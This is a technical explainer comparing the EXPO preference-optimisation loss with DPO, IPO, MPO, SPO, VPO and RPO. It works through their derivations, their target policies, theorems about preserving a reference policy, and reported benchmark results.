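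A different estimate of forward KL would remove the noise at the start of training. At each position in a stored response, one can compute the forward KL from the reference model's full next-token distribution to the policy's. The sum over positions equals, in expectation, the forward KL over whole responses, and both its value and its gradient are exactly zero when the models agree. This requires running the reference model alongside the policy or storing its token probabilities. EXPO instead uses the simpler −log π_θ.

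### Is there really no implicit reward?

EXPO's full title promises "No Need for an Implicit Reward Model". The supervised term can nevertheless be rewritten as

log( 1 + π_θ(y_l|x) / π_θ(y_w|x) ) = −log σ( log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x) ).

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with log π_θ(y|x) as the score. It is also the DPO loss with β = 1 and a uniform reference, since a constant π_ref cancels from the difference of log-ratios. Hu and colleagues use the same identity in a proof in the TYPO paper. One can therefore derive an implicit reward from EXPO's policy, as with DPO's.

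The title is easier to defend as a claim about how the loss is derived. DPO's derivation, unlike EXPO's, requires an unrestricted policy. TYPO's proof considers two responses that the reference policy makes equally likely, with β = 1. In this case, RLHF minimises the reverse KL between π_θ and the policy that matches people's preference odds, while DPO minimises the forward KL between the same two policies. Both reach zero at the same policy if π_θ is unrestricted, but they can lead to different policies under a restriction such as early stopping or weight decay.

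Hu and colleagues tested this with three responses by adding the same weight-decay penalty to both objectives. The resulting policies were almost identical without the penalty and diverged as the penalty increased. EXPO's derivation does not depend on such an equivalence, so weight decay cannot invalidate it, although weight decay can still change which policy training produces.

The separate regulariser is a more substantial difference from DPO. *Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that DPO's loss cannot be split into a KL penalty and a preference term that does not depend on π_ref. Suppose the policy gives the two responses in a pair equal probability, and the reference gives 0.4 to the preferred one and 0.1 to the other. Swapping those two reference probabilities would leave both terms unchanged, whichever direction of KL is used, but with β = 1 it lowers DPO's loss from 1.61 to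 0.22.

### Whole responses can saturate the supervised term

Removing the reference from the supervised term has a practical cost. Consider two responses of 200 tokens each, where the policy gives the tokens of one a typical probability of 55% and those of the other 50%. The first response is then 1.1²⁰⁰ times as likely as the second, or about 190 million times. The table gives the strength of the push on such a pair at the start of training, meaning the number that multiplies ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x):

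| At the start, the preferred response is | EXPO's supervised term | DPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 190 million times as likely as the other | 0.000000005 | 0.05 |
| equally likely | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 190 million times less likely | almost 1 | 0.05 |

DPO compares each response's probability with its probability under the reference, so every pair starts at h = 0, however unlikely one of its responses is. EXPO's supervised term uses the raw probabilities, so its gradient starts near full strength on pairs the reference ranks wrongly and near zero on pairs it ranks correctly. A correctly ranked pair can still have the wrong odds. If 80% of people prefer the likelier response, the policy should make it 4 times as likely as the other, not 190 million times. Only labels from the 20% who disagree would produce a noticeable correction, and a pair with a single label may not have one.

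Differences in length make this worse. With a typical token probability of 50%, a response 100 tokens longer than the other is about 10³⁰ times less likely. The model would then learn from the supervised term mainly on pairs in which the longer response was preferred, and almost nothing on pairs in which the shorter one was, which could push it towards longer answers.

Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens would prevent the saturation. In the 200-token example, the gap shrinks from 19 to 0.095, and both pushes are close to 0.5. Hu and colleagues say length normalisation is common in DPO-like training, even where papers do not state it, and that EXPO could adopt it. However, the term would then fit average probabilities per token, so matching human preferences on that scale would no longer make A four times as likely as B.

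*Soft Preference Optimization* (SPO) offers another adjustment, raising both probabilities in its preference term to a power α before comparing them. Setting α = 1 gives EXPO's supervised term. Setting α = 0.05 reduces the gap of 19 to about 1, so the pushes become 0.28 and 0.72, but it also changes the target. The target probability ratio for an 80% preference becomes 4²⁰, about a trillion, instead of 4.

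### Earlier losses with the same split

Several methods had combined a preference term with a separate regulariser before EXPO. *Soft Preference Optimization* names SLiC, from 2022, as an earlier example. Value-incentivised preference optimisation (VPO) has a similar form, though its derivation starts from uncertainty about the reward. The methods differ mainly in whose responses the regulariser uses:

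| Method | Regulariser | Source of its responses | Samples from the trained policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF (2023) | −log π_θ | Preference or pretraining data | No |
| Maximum preference optimisation (2023) | −log π_θ | Fine-tuning and pretraining data | No |
| SPO (2024) | Reverse KL, token by token | Recent copies of the policy | Yes |
| TYPO (2024) and compositional EXPO (2025) | −log π_θ | Reference policy, sampled beforehand | No |

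Maximum preference optimisation (MPO) is the method most similar to EXPO. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* starts from a preference term with a reverse-KL penalty and notes that the penalty would require samples from the policy. It replaces the penalty with −log π_θ on the supervised fine-tuning data used to train the reference model. Each update sums gradients from the preference pairs, the fine-tuning data and pretraining text, so training requires no samples from either the policy or the reference model.

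MPO's main preference term maximises p_θ, the policy's probability of picking the winner, rather than its logarithm. The derivation uses importance weights, which are harmless here because each pair has only two possible choices. But the gradient for each pair is then scaled by p_θ(1 − p_θ), which approaches zero when the policy is confidently wrong as well as when it is confidently right. In the example of 190 million to one, the policy's preference would barely change on the pair that most needs correcting. Training with this term was slower than DPO, so the MPO paper proposes starting with a weighted version, which is the same as EXPO's supervised term, and switching later.

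MPO's regulariser trains on the fine-tuning data, which the reference model only approximates. It can therefore still change the policy at the start of training, when EXPO's regulariser has an expected gradient of zero. The MPO paper acknowledges that training on this data again can cause overfitting.

The main test of MPO's regulariser used a Mistral 7B model fine-tuned on mathematics problems, which scored 64.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Preference training on Anthropic's dialogue data cut that score to 58.9% with DPO and 58.5% with IPO, while MPO raised it to 67.1%. On the harder MATH benchmark, the score fell from 17.0% to 12.9% with DPO and to 16.0% with MPO. The regulariser clearly protected the model's mathematical ability, but by continuing to train it on mathematics. EXPO's regulariser would use the model's own answers to the chosen prompts, so these results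 do not carry over to it.

A separable loss can still require sampling from the current policy, as SPO's does. Its preference term needs only labelled pairs, but its regulariser is reverse KL, so SPO generates a batch of responses from the current policy every T steps and reuses them until the next batch. This makes SPO semi-online, and its paper describes the computation needed for sampling as the method's main limitation.

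For each sampled response, SPO sums the reverse KL between the two models' next-token distributions at every position. Unlike the difference of whole-response log-probabilities, this sum has a useful gradient when a program treats the samples as fixed data. The gradient is still biased because it ignores how changing early tokens alters which continuations follow, and reusing old samples adds further error. SPO uses this biased gradient because it is less noisy.

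In an ablation with a Llama 2 7B model, the SPO paper compared this regulariser with three that use only the preference data. Each figure is the best win rate over the fine-tuned starting model during training:

| Regulariser | Win rate |
|---|---|
| −log π_θ on preferred responses | 54.1% |
| Token-by-token reverse KL on labelled responses | 59.7% |
| Importance-weighted reverse KL on labelled responses | 59.9% |
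| Token-by-token reverse KL on policy samples | 60.8% |

The evaluation set, AlpacaEval 2, has 805 questions, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. The small advantage of policy samples over the two reverse-KL alternatives is therefore weak evidence that they work better. Using the log-probability of preferred responses as the regulariser did clearly worse. This term has the same formula as EXPO's regulariser but is applied to labelled winners. The ablation had no version that used responses sampled from the reference model.

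## Which policy EXPO aims at, and the tests of it

When λ is close to zero, EXPO's preference term dominates. That term is lowest when the policy's odds between any two responses equal the human preference odds. Such a policy is *preference-proportional*, written π*. Hu and colleagues call it BT-optimal (BT for Bradley–Terry). If the Bradley–Terry model holds, π*(y|x) equals e^{r(x, y)} divided by the sum of e^r over all responses, so there is exactly one such policy. DPO and RLHF have a different target, which is easiest to see on a prompt with only two possible responses.

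### Two responses

Suppose a share p of people prefer response a to response b. The reference policy gives a with probability ρ, and the trained policy gives it with probability q. EXPO's loss is then

−(p + λρ) · log q − (1 − p + λ(1 − ρ)) · log(1 − q),

which is lowest at

q = (p + λρ) / (1 + λ).

This is a weighted average of the human preference and the reference probability. DPO's loss is lowest when σ(β·h) = p, so its odds are

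q/(1 − q) = ρ/(1 − ρ) · ( p/(1 − p) )^(1/β).

DPO therefore multiplies the reference odds by a factor that depends only on p and β. The table gives q for both losses. (λ and β are on different scales, so the columns don't match up one to one.)

| p | ρ | EXPO, λ = 1 | EXPO, λ = 0.1 | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.75 | over 0.9999 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 | over 0.9999 |
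| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, the reference policy already matches the human preference. EXPO leaves it unchanged at every λ, while DPO with β = 1 moves it to 90%.

In the last two rows, the dataset has a single label for the pair, in favour of a. Unlike DPO, EXPO still gives b some probability. But a single label stops EXPO from preserving a good reference. If 75% of people prefer a and the reference gives it 75% of the time, EXPO with λ = 0.1 raises the probability of a to 0.98 when the label favours a and lowers it to 0.07 when the label favours b. The average over many such prompts is still 0.75, because EXPO's formula is linear in p. A network might recover that average if it treats similar prompts alike, but not if it fits each label separately.

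### A response nobody compared

Now add a third response, c, which no judge has compared with the others. The preference term depends only on the ratio between a and b. The regulariser separates into a part for c's probability and a part for how a and b divide the rest, so one can minimise the two independently. With ρ_a, ρ_b and ρ_c as the reference probabilities, the result is

- probability of c: ρ_c
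- a's share of the remainder: (p + λρ_a) / (1 + λ(ρ_a + ρ_b)).

EXPO thus leaves c at its reference probability for every positive λ. In the egg question, suppose 75% of judges prefer "seven minutes" to "it depends", and nobody has compared the joke with either. With λ = 0.1, the probabilities of the three answers move from 50%, 49% and 1% under the reference to 72%, 27% and 1%. DPO and IPO don't constrain the joke's probability. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this lack of constraint *likelihood underdetermination* and link it to models drifting into unexpected outputs, much as if they were exploiting a faulty reward model.

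Holding c's probability fixed is a cautious choice. If c is a bad answer that the reference policy gives a third of the time, EXPO will keep that probability, because the data contain no evidence against c. RLHF would score c with its reward model and make it rarer if the score were low and accurate.

In the formula for a's share, λ is always multiplied by reference probabilities, which are tiny for real text, so λ has much less effect than in the two-response example. Suppose a and b each have a reference probability of 0.5%, with the other 99% spread over unlabelled responses. With one label and λ = 0.1, a's share of the pair is 99.95%, compared with 95% when a and b were the only possible responses. The probability of b falls from 0.5% to 0.0005%. The effect is far more extreme for responses hundreds of tokens long, so on singly labelled data EXPO's exact minimiser nearly eliminates the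 losing response, as DPO's does. EXPO still ensures that the freed probability goes to the winner and that the probabilities of unlabelled responses don't change.

All of this assumes that each response's probability can move freely. A network with shared parameters will only approximate it.

### Preserving a good reference

The first two rows of the table contain the main idea of a theorem about pairwise losses. Hu and colleagues group DPO, IPO, the rest of the GPO family and f-DPO under the name *quasi-convex preference optimisation* (QPO). Every QPO loss averages

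ψ( μ[ π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ] − μ[ π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

over the labelled pairs, where μ is an increasing function (the logarithm in DPO) and ψ is a curve with a single valley.

Divide the prompts into good ones, where π_ref already equals π*, and bad ones, where it does not. One would like training to fix the bad prompts and leave the good ones alone. The theorem says that if the minimiser of a QPO loss moves closer to π* on the bad prompts, it must move away from π* on some good ones. It assumes that

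- each prompt has a single pair of responses in the preference data,
- the labels follow a Bradley–Terry model, with every preference strictly between 0 and 1, and
- at least one good prompt and one bad prompt have the same preference probability.

The proof also treats every prompt's probabilities as freely adjustable. Hu and colleagues say they could relax the first assumption, but the statement would be messier.

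The difference inside ψ, here called the *shift*, is zero when the policy equals the reference. On each prompt, the shift that minimises the loss depends on the preference probability and on β, but not on the reference. Two prompts with the same preference probability therefore get the same shift, even if the reference is good on one and bad on the other. In the first two rows of the table, p is 0.75, and DPO with β = 1 triples the odds. This raises the probability from 0.50 to the correct value of 0.75 where the reference is bad, but from 0.75 to 0.90 where it is good. A larger β would make both shifts smaller, reducing the error on the second prompt but also the improvement on the first.

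EXPO avoids this limitation because its preference term and regulariser are separate. On a good prompt, π* minimises both terms for any value of λ, and the policy can still improve on bad prompts.

How badly this reflects on DPO depends on the definition of a good policy. Hu and colleagues used a looser definition in the TYPO paper, where a policy was BT-optimal if it gave the more popular response in each pair the higher probability. By that standard, the move from 0.75 to 0.90 does no harm because the ranking stays the same, but the 2025 definition requires the policy to match the exact proportions.

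### As the regularisation vanishes

A second theorem concerns the extremes of β or λ. With very strong regularisation, any sensible method should return the reference policy. Hu and colleagues say a loss meets the *strong interpolation criterion* if it also approaches π* as regularisation vanishes, with other policies in between. It meets the *weak* criterion if it instead approaches a policy that always gives the single best response.

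DPO meets the weak criterion if every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, a condition that fails on data with one label per pair. IPO meets the weak criterion without that condition. EXPO meets the strong criterion, which no QPO loss can meet.

The reason is again that the shift does not depend on the reference. A fixed shift takes references with different odds to different policies, so to reach π* from any reference, a loss would have to shift each one by a different amount. The final policy stops depending on the reference only if the shift grows without limit, and then one response gets all the probability. DPO can still reach π* by coincidence, as it does with β = 1 in the first row of the table, because the reference there is uniform.

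For the strong criterion, Hu and colleagues assume that the compared pairs come from the reference policy, so that with unlimited data every pair of responses appears. If c never appears in a comparison, EXPO leaves its probability at ρ_c even as λ approaches zero, which may differ from its probability under π*.

### Matching proportions or maximising reward

Under ideal conditions, exact RLHF has the same optimum as DPO, so neither failure is specific to offline training. Exact RLHF also moves the good reference from 0.75 to 0.90 and collapses to the best response as β goes to zero. Hu and colleagues use this limit in their proof for DPO. EXPO therefore changes the goal from maximising reward to matching preference proportions.

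One can make the same change while training on-policy. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term *preference collapse* for cases in which RLHF nearly ignores a minority's preferences. They point out that pure reward maximisation picks one response every time even if people split 51% to 49%, and that a KL penalty brings in the reference model's bias, even with a perfect reward model. Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus and maximises

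E_{y∼π_θ}[ r(x, y) − log π_θ(y|x) ].

This objective equals −KL(π_θ || π*) plus a constant, so π* is its unique optimum. It averages over the policy's own responses, and Xiao and colleagues trained with PPO. They measured the KL divergence between the trained model and the distribution that the reward model implies. Compared with standard RLHF, a version of their method reduced this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama 2 7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B.

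The proportions of preferences matter when disagreement reflects real differences between people. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, a restaurant chain asks a model whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish, and the chain's decision depends on whether customers split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80. A model that always names the majority's choice hides the size of the split. Hu and colleagues give a milder case, in which people like two answers about equally and strongly dislike a third. A proportional policy gives the first two about equally often, while a reward maximiser always gives whichever is slightly preferred.

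When a question has one right answer, disagreement among labels is mostly error, and a policy should not reproduce it. EXPO preserves a reference policy that matches the label proportions, but it worsens one that favours the correct answer more than the labels do. Suppose 90% of labels favour the correct answer to an arithmetic question and the reference policy gives that answer 99% of the time. EXPO with λ = 0.1 lowers that to 91%, raising the error rate from 1% to 9%. RLHF with β = 1 and a reward model that matches the labels raises the rate of correct answers to 99.9%.

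π* also works poorly when there are many possible responses. If there is one excellent answer and 1,000 mediocre ones, each of which loses to it 99% of the time, the proportional policy gives the excellent answer only 9% of the time, because the mediocre ones together outweigh it. In language, the number of poor responses is practically endless. Xiao and colleagues address this by restricting their method to responses that resemble natural language. EXPO uses its regulariser for the same purpose, so one would probably not want to use it with λ close to zero, even though its theory is cleanest in that limit.

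### The regression variant

EXPO's regression loss uses the reference policy as a judge, in the same way as the trained policy, and averages

( p_θ − [ λ · p_ref + (1 − λ) ] )²

over the labelled pairs. Here p_θ and p_ref are the two policies' probabilities of picking the winner, and λ lies between 0 and 1. For each pair the minimiser is λ times the reference's preference plus (1 − λ) times the human one. Labels can stand in for the unknown human probability because, in a squared loss, replacing a target with noisy samples that average to it adds only a constant. IPO-style losses on log-ratios could not use this trick to mix in the reference, as Hu and colleagues note, since the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms.

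With two responses, the two EXPO losses have the same family of minimisers. A λ of 0.1 in the compositional loss corresponds to 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, in the regression loss. With three responses, the minimisers differ because the regression loss depends only on the ratio of probabilities within each compared pair. An uncompared response can therefore take any probability, as in DPO. Hu and colleagues state the preservation result for both losses, but when only one pair among many possible responses is compared, π* is only one of the regression loss's many minimisers.

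Its gradient also contains the factor p_θ(1 − p_θ), so it shares MPO's weakness on pairs in which one response starts out much more likely than the other. If the implementation uses whole-response probabilities, as the formula does, most of the learning must come from pairs whose two responses are about equally likely under the model.

### Tests with three responses

Hu and colleagues first checked the theorems on small artificial problems adapted from the IPO experiments. The problems used three responses, with π* = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and a reference policy of (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The policy had one adjustable score per response, and the preference data covered all three pairs, with probabilities taken from π*. They compared EXPO with DPO, IPO and a version of f-DPO based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

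At a regularisation strength of 10⁻⁵, compositional EXPO converged to π*, while the other three methods put all their probability on the first response. At a strength of 100, every method stayed at the reference policy.

A strength of 10⁻⁵ is far below what anyone would use, but DPO also collapses at common settings. Its exact solution here is proportional to π_ref · π*^(1/β), which gives the first response 99.9% at β = 0.1. At β = 1 the solution is (0.63, 0.32, 0.05), close to π*. A developer could therefore get roughly proportional output from DPO on this problem, but would struggle to choose the right β without knowing π*.

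The preservation test used two prompts. On the good prompt, the reference policy already matched π*, with both at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). On the bad prompt, the reference policy was (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and π* was (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). Only EXPO both preserved the policy on the good prompt at every λ and improved it on the bad prompt over a broad range of λ.

The choice of bad prompt matters. Its first and third responses are equally popular, so DPO and RLHF keep the reference's 3 to 1 ratio between them at every β. As the second response becomes rarer, the first, which was already too common, becomes more so. DPO's exact solution is further from π* than the reference is at every β, measured by the sum of absolute differences between probabilities. The test shows clearly that reward maximisation and proportional matching lead to different policies. It is weaker evidence about the trade-off in the theorem,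 because DPO never improves on the reference for the bad prompt.

These experiments check the mathematics. The policies could represent any distribution and were trained to convergence on true preference probabilities, so the experiments do not test how EXPO generalises from a few labels.

### Tests on language models

For the first realistic test, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on the preferred responses in Anthropic's dialogue data, then trained it for one epoch with each loss. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with the dataset's preferred ones, shown in random order, and judged helpfulness and harmlessness together. Both EXPO variants won more often than DPO and IPO. They also beat KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad, and SimPO, which drops the reference policy and normalises for length. EXPO also did better than DPO and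 IPO in a second test, on IMDb film reviews.

Hu and colleagues show these win rates only in charts, so the margins are hard to state. The comparison may also be unfair to DPO and IPO. Both ran with β = 0.1, and the paper describes no search over other values. But for the regression version of EXPO, they tried at least two values of λ on the dialogue data, 0.2 and 0.5, and found little difference.

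If EXPO really matches proportions better, its outputs should be more varied. Hu and colleagues sampled 25 answers to each test prompt in the dialogue data and computed four measures:

| Method | Entropy per token (higher is more varied) | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Distinct words | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.033 | 0.93 | 0.018 | 0.29 |
| EXPO, compositional | 0.036 | 0.90 | 0.025 | 0.35 |
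| EXPO, regression | 0.035 | 0.88 | 0.023 | 0.33 |

Self-BLEU measures how much the answers to one prompt overlap with each other. EXPO scores better on all four measures, although the gaps in entropy and overlap are modest. The comparison leaves out the fine-tuned starting model, so it doesn't show how much variety each method lost. A policy could also look more varied than DPO's simply because it had moved less from its reference, without matching anyone's preferences.

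The largest experiment started from a Llama 3 8B model that had undergone supervised fine-tuning on chat conversations. Preference training used UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated ratings. The test was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own. Because the judge tends to favour long answers, the benchmark also reports a win rate corrected for length.

| Method | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
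|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.33% | 4.04% |
| DPO | 14.62% | 16.71% |
| IPO | 11.16% | 13.31% |
| EXPO, regression | 14.64% | 20.32% |

EXPO and DPO have about the same raw win rate, so EXPO's lead comes entirely from the correction for length. That lead still matters, because a model that does equally well with shorter answers is usually better. With 805 questions, a raw win rate near 15% has a standard error of roughly 1.2 percentage points, and a lead of 3.6 points is probably not due only to the choice of questions. But the table gives one figure per method, with no measure of how much results would vary across repeated training runs. The β values for DPO and IPO came from an earlier paper, and Hu and colleagues caution that their batch size differed from prior work, so those values may not have been the best here.

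A lead of this size over DPO is also not rare. *IRPO* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tuned eleven existing methods on several models. On Mistral 7B, trained on the same preference dataset, DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 15.1% and SimPO reached 21.8%. EXPO's AlpacaEval comparison omits SimPO and KTO, although its Pythia comparison includes both.

The figure of 20.32% on AlpacaEval 2 is for the regression variant only, and the compositional loss has no reported score on that benchmark. The evidence for the compositional loss on language models consists of the Pythia tests and the measures of variety, so it is considerably weaker than a reader might infer from the 20.32%.

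These tests also don't measure preservation directly. One way to do that is to check abilities the starting model already had, as Jang and colleagues did for other losses on Llama 3 8B Instruct. The model's score on the GSM8K mathematics test fell from 78.1% to 51.2% after DPO, 56.6% after SimPO and 54.6% after IRPO. IRPO is Jang and colleagues' own method, which replaces the reference policy in the KL penalty with the unknown policy behind the preferred responses. These drops may come mainly from shared parameters rather than from the mechanism in Hu and colleagues' theorem, so it is an open question whether EXPO would prevent them.

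Independent evidence on EXPO is limited. Jang and colleagues, who address the related problem of a poor reference policy, did not use EXPO as a baseline. Kim, Sakanaveeti and Dimou find the case for EXPO persuasive in their graduate course report, *From Implicit Rewards to Explicit Objectives for Human Preference Alignment*, but they rerun none of the experiments. They also raise concerns about the reliance on GPT-4 as judge and the simplicity of the artificial problems.

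### The defence of offline training

The EXPO paper compares EXPO only with other offline losses. With no on-policy method such as PPO among the baselines, the results cannot show whether EXPO narrows the gap between offline losses and RLHF. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that several studies have found online training better, and they give three reasons to keep working on offline losses.

Their main reason is that those studies mostly compared online training with DPO or similar losses. If part of DPO's disadvantage comes from faults that EXPO corrects, an offline loss without those faults might do better against PPO. This is a fair point about the earlier comparisons, but EXPO's improvement against PPO remains a hypothesis, which a single PPO baseline would have begun to test. The argument also covers only faults in the loss, and EXPO still lacks a reward model's scores for unlabelled responses.

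They also observe that many of the studies favouring online training recommend running DPO online, on freshly sampled and labelled pairs, and some suggest the same for IPO. The choice of loss would still matter, whatever the source of the responses. Xiao and colleagues' use of PPO to pursue π* also supports this, since it shows that one can choose the target and the sampling scheme separately.

The last, practical reason is that offline training is simpler and may come with convergence guarantees, so it suits prototypes and teams with little computing power even if it is sometimes worse.

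Hu and colleagues also mention a variant they did not try, which replaces the regulariser with reverse KL and optimises it with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. This would keep EXPO's preference term and add samples from the current policy. Comparing it with the original would show the combined effect of adding those samples and changing the KL direction.

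## VPO and RPO: a similar loss derived from reward uncertainty

Value-incentivised preference optimisation (VPO) and regularised preference optimisation (RPO), both from 2024, add much the same regulariser as EXPO, but they do so because a reward estimated from a fixed set of labels may be wrong in places. Both keep DPO's preference term, so they still optimise for high reward, whereas EXPO is designed to match preference proportions.

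### Pessimism about the reward

Reward estimates are least reliable for responses with few labels. Some of these estimates are too high, and a policy that maximises the estimated reward tends to favour those responses. In online training, the policy would produce such a response, a judge would mark it down, and the estimate would fall. With fixed data, there are no new labels to correct the mistake. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning therefore often use *pessimism*, which means evaluating each policy by the lowest value compatible with the data.

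Suppose judges compared answer A with a standard answer 100 times and preferred A 75 times, but compared answer B with the standard answer only once and preferred B. The best-fitting reward is 1.1 higher for A than for the standard answer and infinitely higher for B, so a reward maximiser would choose B. A pessimist would instead judge each answer by the lowest reward whose log-likelihood is within 2 of the best. That reward is 0.65 above the standard answer's for A and 1.85 below it for B, so the pessimist would choose A.

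Write ℓ(r) for the reward-model loss summed over the N labelled pairs, and J(r, π) for the RLHF objective with r as the reward. Standard pessimism solves

max_π min_{r∈R_δ} J(r, π), with R_δ = { r : ℓ(r) ≤ min ℓ + δ }.

With a large neural network as the reward model, it is impractical to search R_δ for the worst reward for every candidate policy.

### Deriving VPO's loss

*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* avoids the search by penalising the reward itself. Offline VPO chooses the reward that minimises

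ℓ(r) + α · J*(r), with J*(r) = max_π J(r, π),

and then the policy that is optimal for that reward. J*(r) is the best value that r allows. A reward model can give an unlabelled response a huge score without fitting the labels any worse, but the huge score raises J*. The penalty therefore favours a more modest reward with the same fit.

In this form the problem has no solution. Subtracting 100 from every reward lowers J* by 100 but leaves ℓ unchanged, because ℓ depends only on differences between rewards. VPO prevents this by requiring the reward to average zero over responses from a chosen *calibration policy*, π_cal.

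For a single prompt, the DPO derivation gives J*(r) = β log Z(x) and r(x, y) = β log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x). If we average the second equation over π_cal, its left side becomes zero, which leaves

J*(r) = −β · E_{y∼π_cal}[ log π_r(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ].

Replacing π_r with the trainable policy π_θ and dropping the constant log π_ref gives the VPO loss:

L(θ) = −Σ log σ( β·h_θ ) − αβ · E_{x, y∼π_cal}[ log π_θ(y|x) ].

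The first term is DPO's loss, summed over the labelled pairs. The second equals αβ times the forward KL from the calibration policy, KL(π_cal || π_θ), plus a constant.

The egg question gives a numerical check. With β = 1, rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and the reference policy as π_cal, the average reward under π_cal is 0.5, so the centred rewards are 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. J* and the forward KL from the reference to the optimal policy are then both 0.12.

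VPO is closely related to standard pessimism. If the order of the minimum and maximum does not matter, its policy also solves

max_π min_r { J(r, π) + ℓ(r)/α }.

Each policy is then evaluated under its worst-case reward, with an added term that is larger for rewards that fit the labels badly. This has the same effect as searching a set R_δ whose width depends on α and the policy, without having to construct the set. Reversing the sign of the penalty gives the online version of VPO, which favours optimistic rewards so that the policy tries responses whose rewards are uncertain.

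### The reference inside the preference term

If π_cal is π_ref, VPO's second term is EXPO's regulariser, so SGD can minimise the whole loss in the same way. Dividing VPO's loss by N makes the preference term an average, and EXPO's λ then corresponds to αβ/N. VPO's theory sets α = √N, so λ is β/√N, and the pessimism weakens as the number of labelled pairs grows. With β = 0.1 and 60,000 pairs, λ is about 0.0004.

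However, VPO's preference term also contains π_ref, through h_θ, and this is enough to lose EXPO's preservation property. In the earlier two-response case, with p as the human preference for the first response and ρ and q as its probabilities under the reference and trained policies, the loss is lowest when

β · [ σ(β·h) − p ] + λ · (q − ρ) = 0, with h = log( q/(1−q) ) − log( ρ/(1−ρ) ).

At q = ρ the left side is β(½ − p), so the reference stays in place only if people are evenly split. If p and ρ are both 0.75 and β = 1, the minimisers are:

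| λ | 0 (DPO) | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPO | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| EXPO | – | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

VPO moves the policy because its objective, like that of exact RLHF, favours high reward. Keeping the reference in the preference term avoids the saturation that weakens EXPO's supervised term on long responses. An unlabelled third response keeps its reference probability under both losses.

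### RPO and the choice of preferred responses

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, start from the maximin problem. For each policy π, an adversary picks the reward that minimises

η · { E_{y∼π, y′∼π_base}[ r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ] − β·KL(π || π_ref) } + ℓ(r)/N,

and RPO chooses the policy for which this minimum is highest. Subtracting the reward of a baseline policy, π_base, removes the free constant, as π_cal does in VPO. Exchanging the maximum and minimum and repeating the DPO substitution gives

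DPO loss + ηβ · E_{x, y∼π_base}[ −log π_θ(y|x) ].

This is VPO's loss in different notation. The theory allows several choices of π_base, as long as the labelled data cover it. Liu and colleagues' experiments use the preferred responses in the dataset, so the extra term becomes a supervised fine-tuning loss on those responses.

That choice means RPO takes less compute than a version with reference samples, because it needs no generation before training and the DPO term already computes log π_θ for each preferred response. But the extra term no longer keeps the policy close to π_ref. It pushes up the probability of the preferred responses from the first step, even while the policy still equals the reference.

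The term also counteracts the drop in the preferred response's probability that DPO can cause. On each pair, DPO pushes the preferred response up and the other down with equal strength, βw, where w = σ(−β·h). RPO adds ηβ to the upward push only, so the ratio of the two pushes becomes 1 + η/w. Liu and colleagues say that adjusting DPO's β, by contrast, changes only the size of each pair's gradient.

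They illustrate the effect on unlabelled responses with three answers whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, and a single label that prefers a to b. The table adds the result with reference samples, taking β = 1 and a regulariser weight of 0.1:

| Policy | a | b | c (unlabelled) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| One of DPO's many minimisers | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
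| RPO with preferred responses | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| DPO plus forward KL from the reference | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.88 |

RPO does best here because c is a bad answer. If c's true reward were 2, the data would look the same, but RPO would still score 1.00 and the version with reference samples would score 1.08. Imitating the winners takes probability away from unlabelled responses, whether they are good or bad. With real text, a network cannot eliminate them so completely, but the effect is in the same direction.

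### What the guarantees need

Let V(π) be a policy's expected true reward and π̂ the policy that RPO's maximin problem returns. For any comparison policy π, Liu and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

V(π) − V(π̂) ≤ [ √6·(1 + e^R)²·(C² + 1)·ι + 4·KL(π || π_ref) ] / (4√N).

Here R is the largest possible reward, and ι = √log(𝒩/δ), where 𝒩 measures the size of the class of reward models. The data condition enters through C, which is the largest value over the class of a reward model's average error when comparing π's responses with π_base's, divided by its root-mean-square error on the labelled pairs. If C is small, a reward model that is accurate on the labelled pairs must also be accurate on that comparison.

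Under this bound, the trained policy is nearly as good as any policy that the labelled pairs cover well, with a shortfall proportional to 1/√N. The data need not cover bad policies that the optimiser might otherwise choose. The constants are too large for the bound to predict real performance, since (1 + e^R)² is about 22,000 when R = 5.

VPO's theorem assumes that the reward is linear in a vector of known features, φ(x, y). With α = √N and high probability,

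J*(r*) − J(r*, π̂) ≤ O( [ C₁ · ‖E_{π*}[φ]‖_M + C₂ ] / √N ),

where r* is the true reward, π* its optimal policy, and M the inverse of the average of Δφ·Δφᵀ + I/N over the labelled pairs, with Δφ the difference between a pair's features. The norm is large if the optimal policy's responses have features that barely differ within the labelled pairs.

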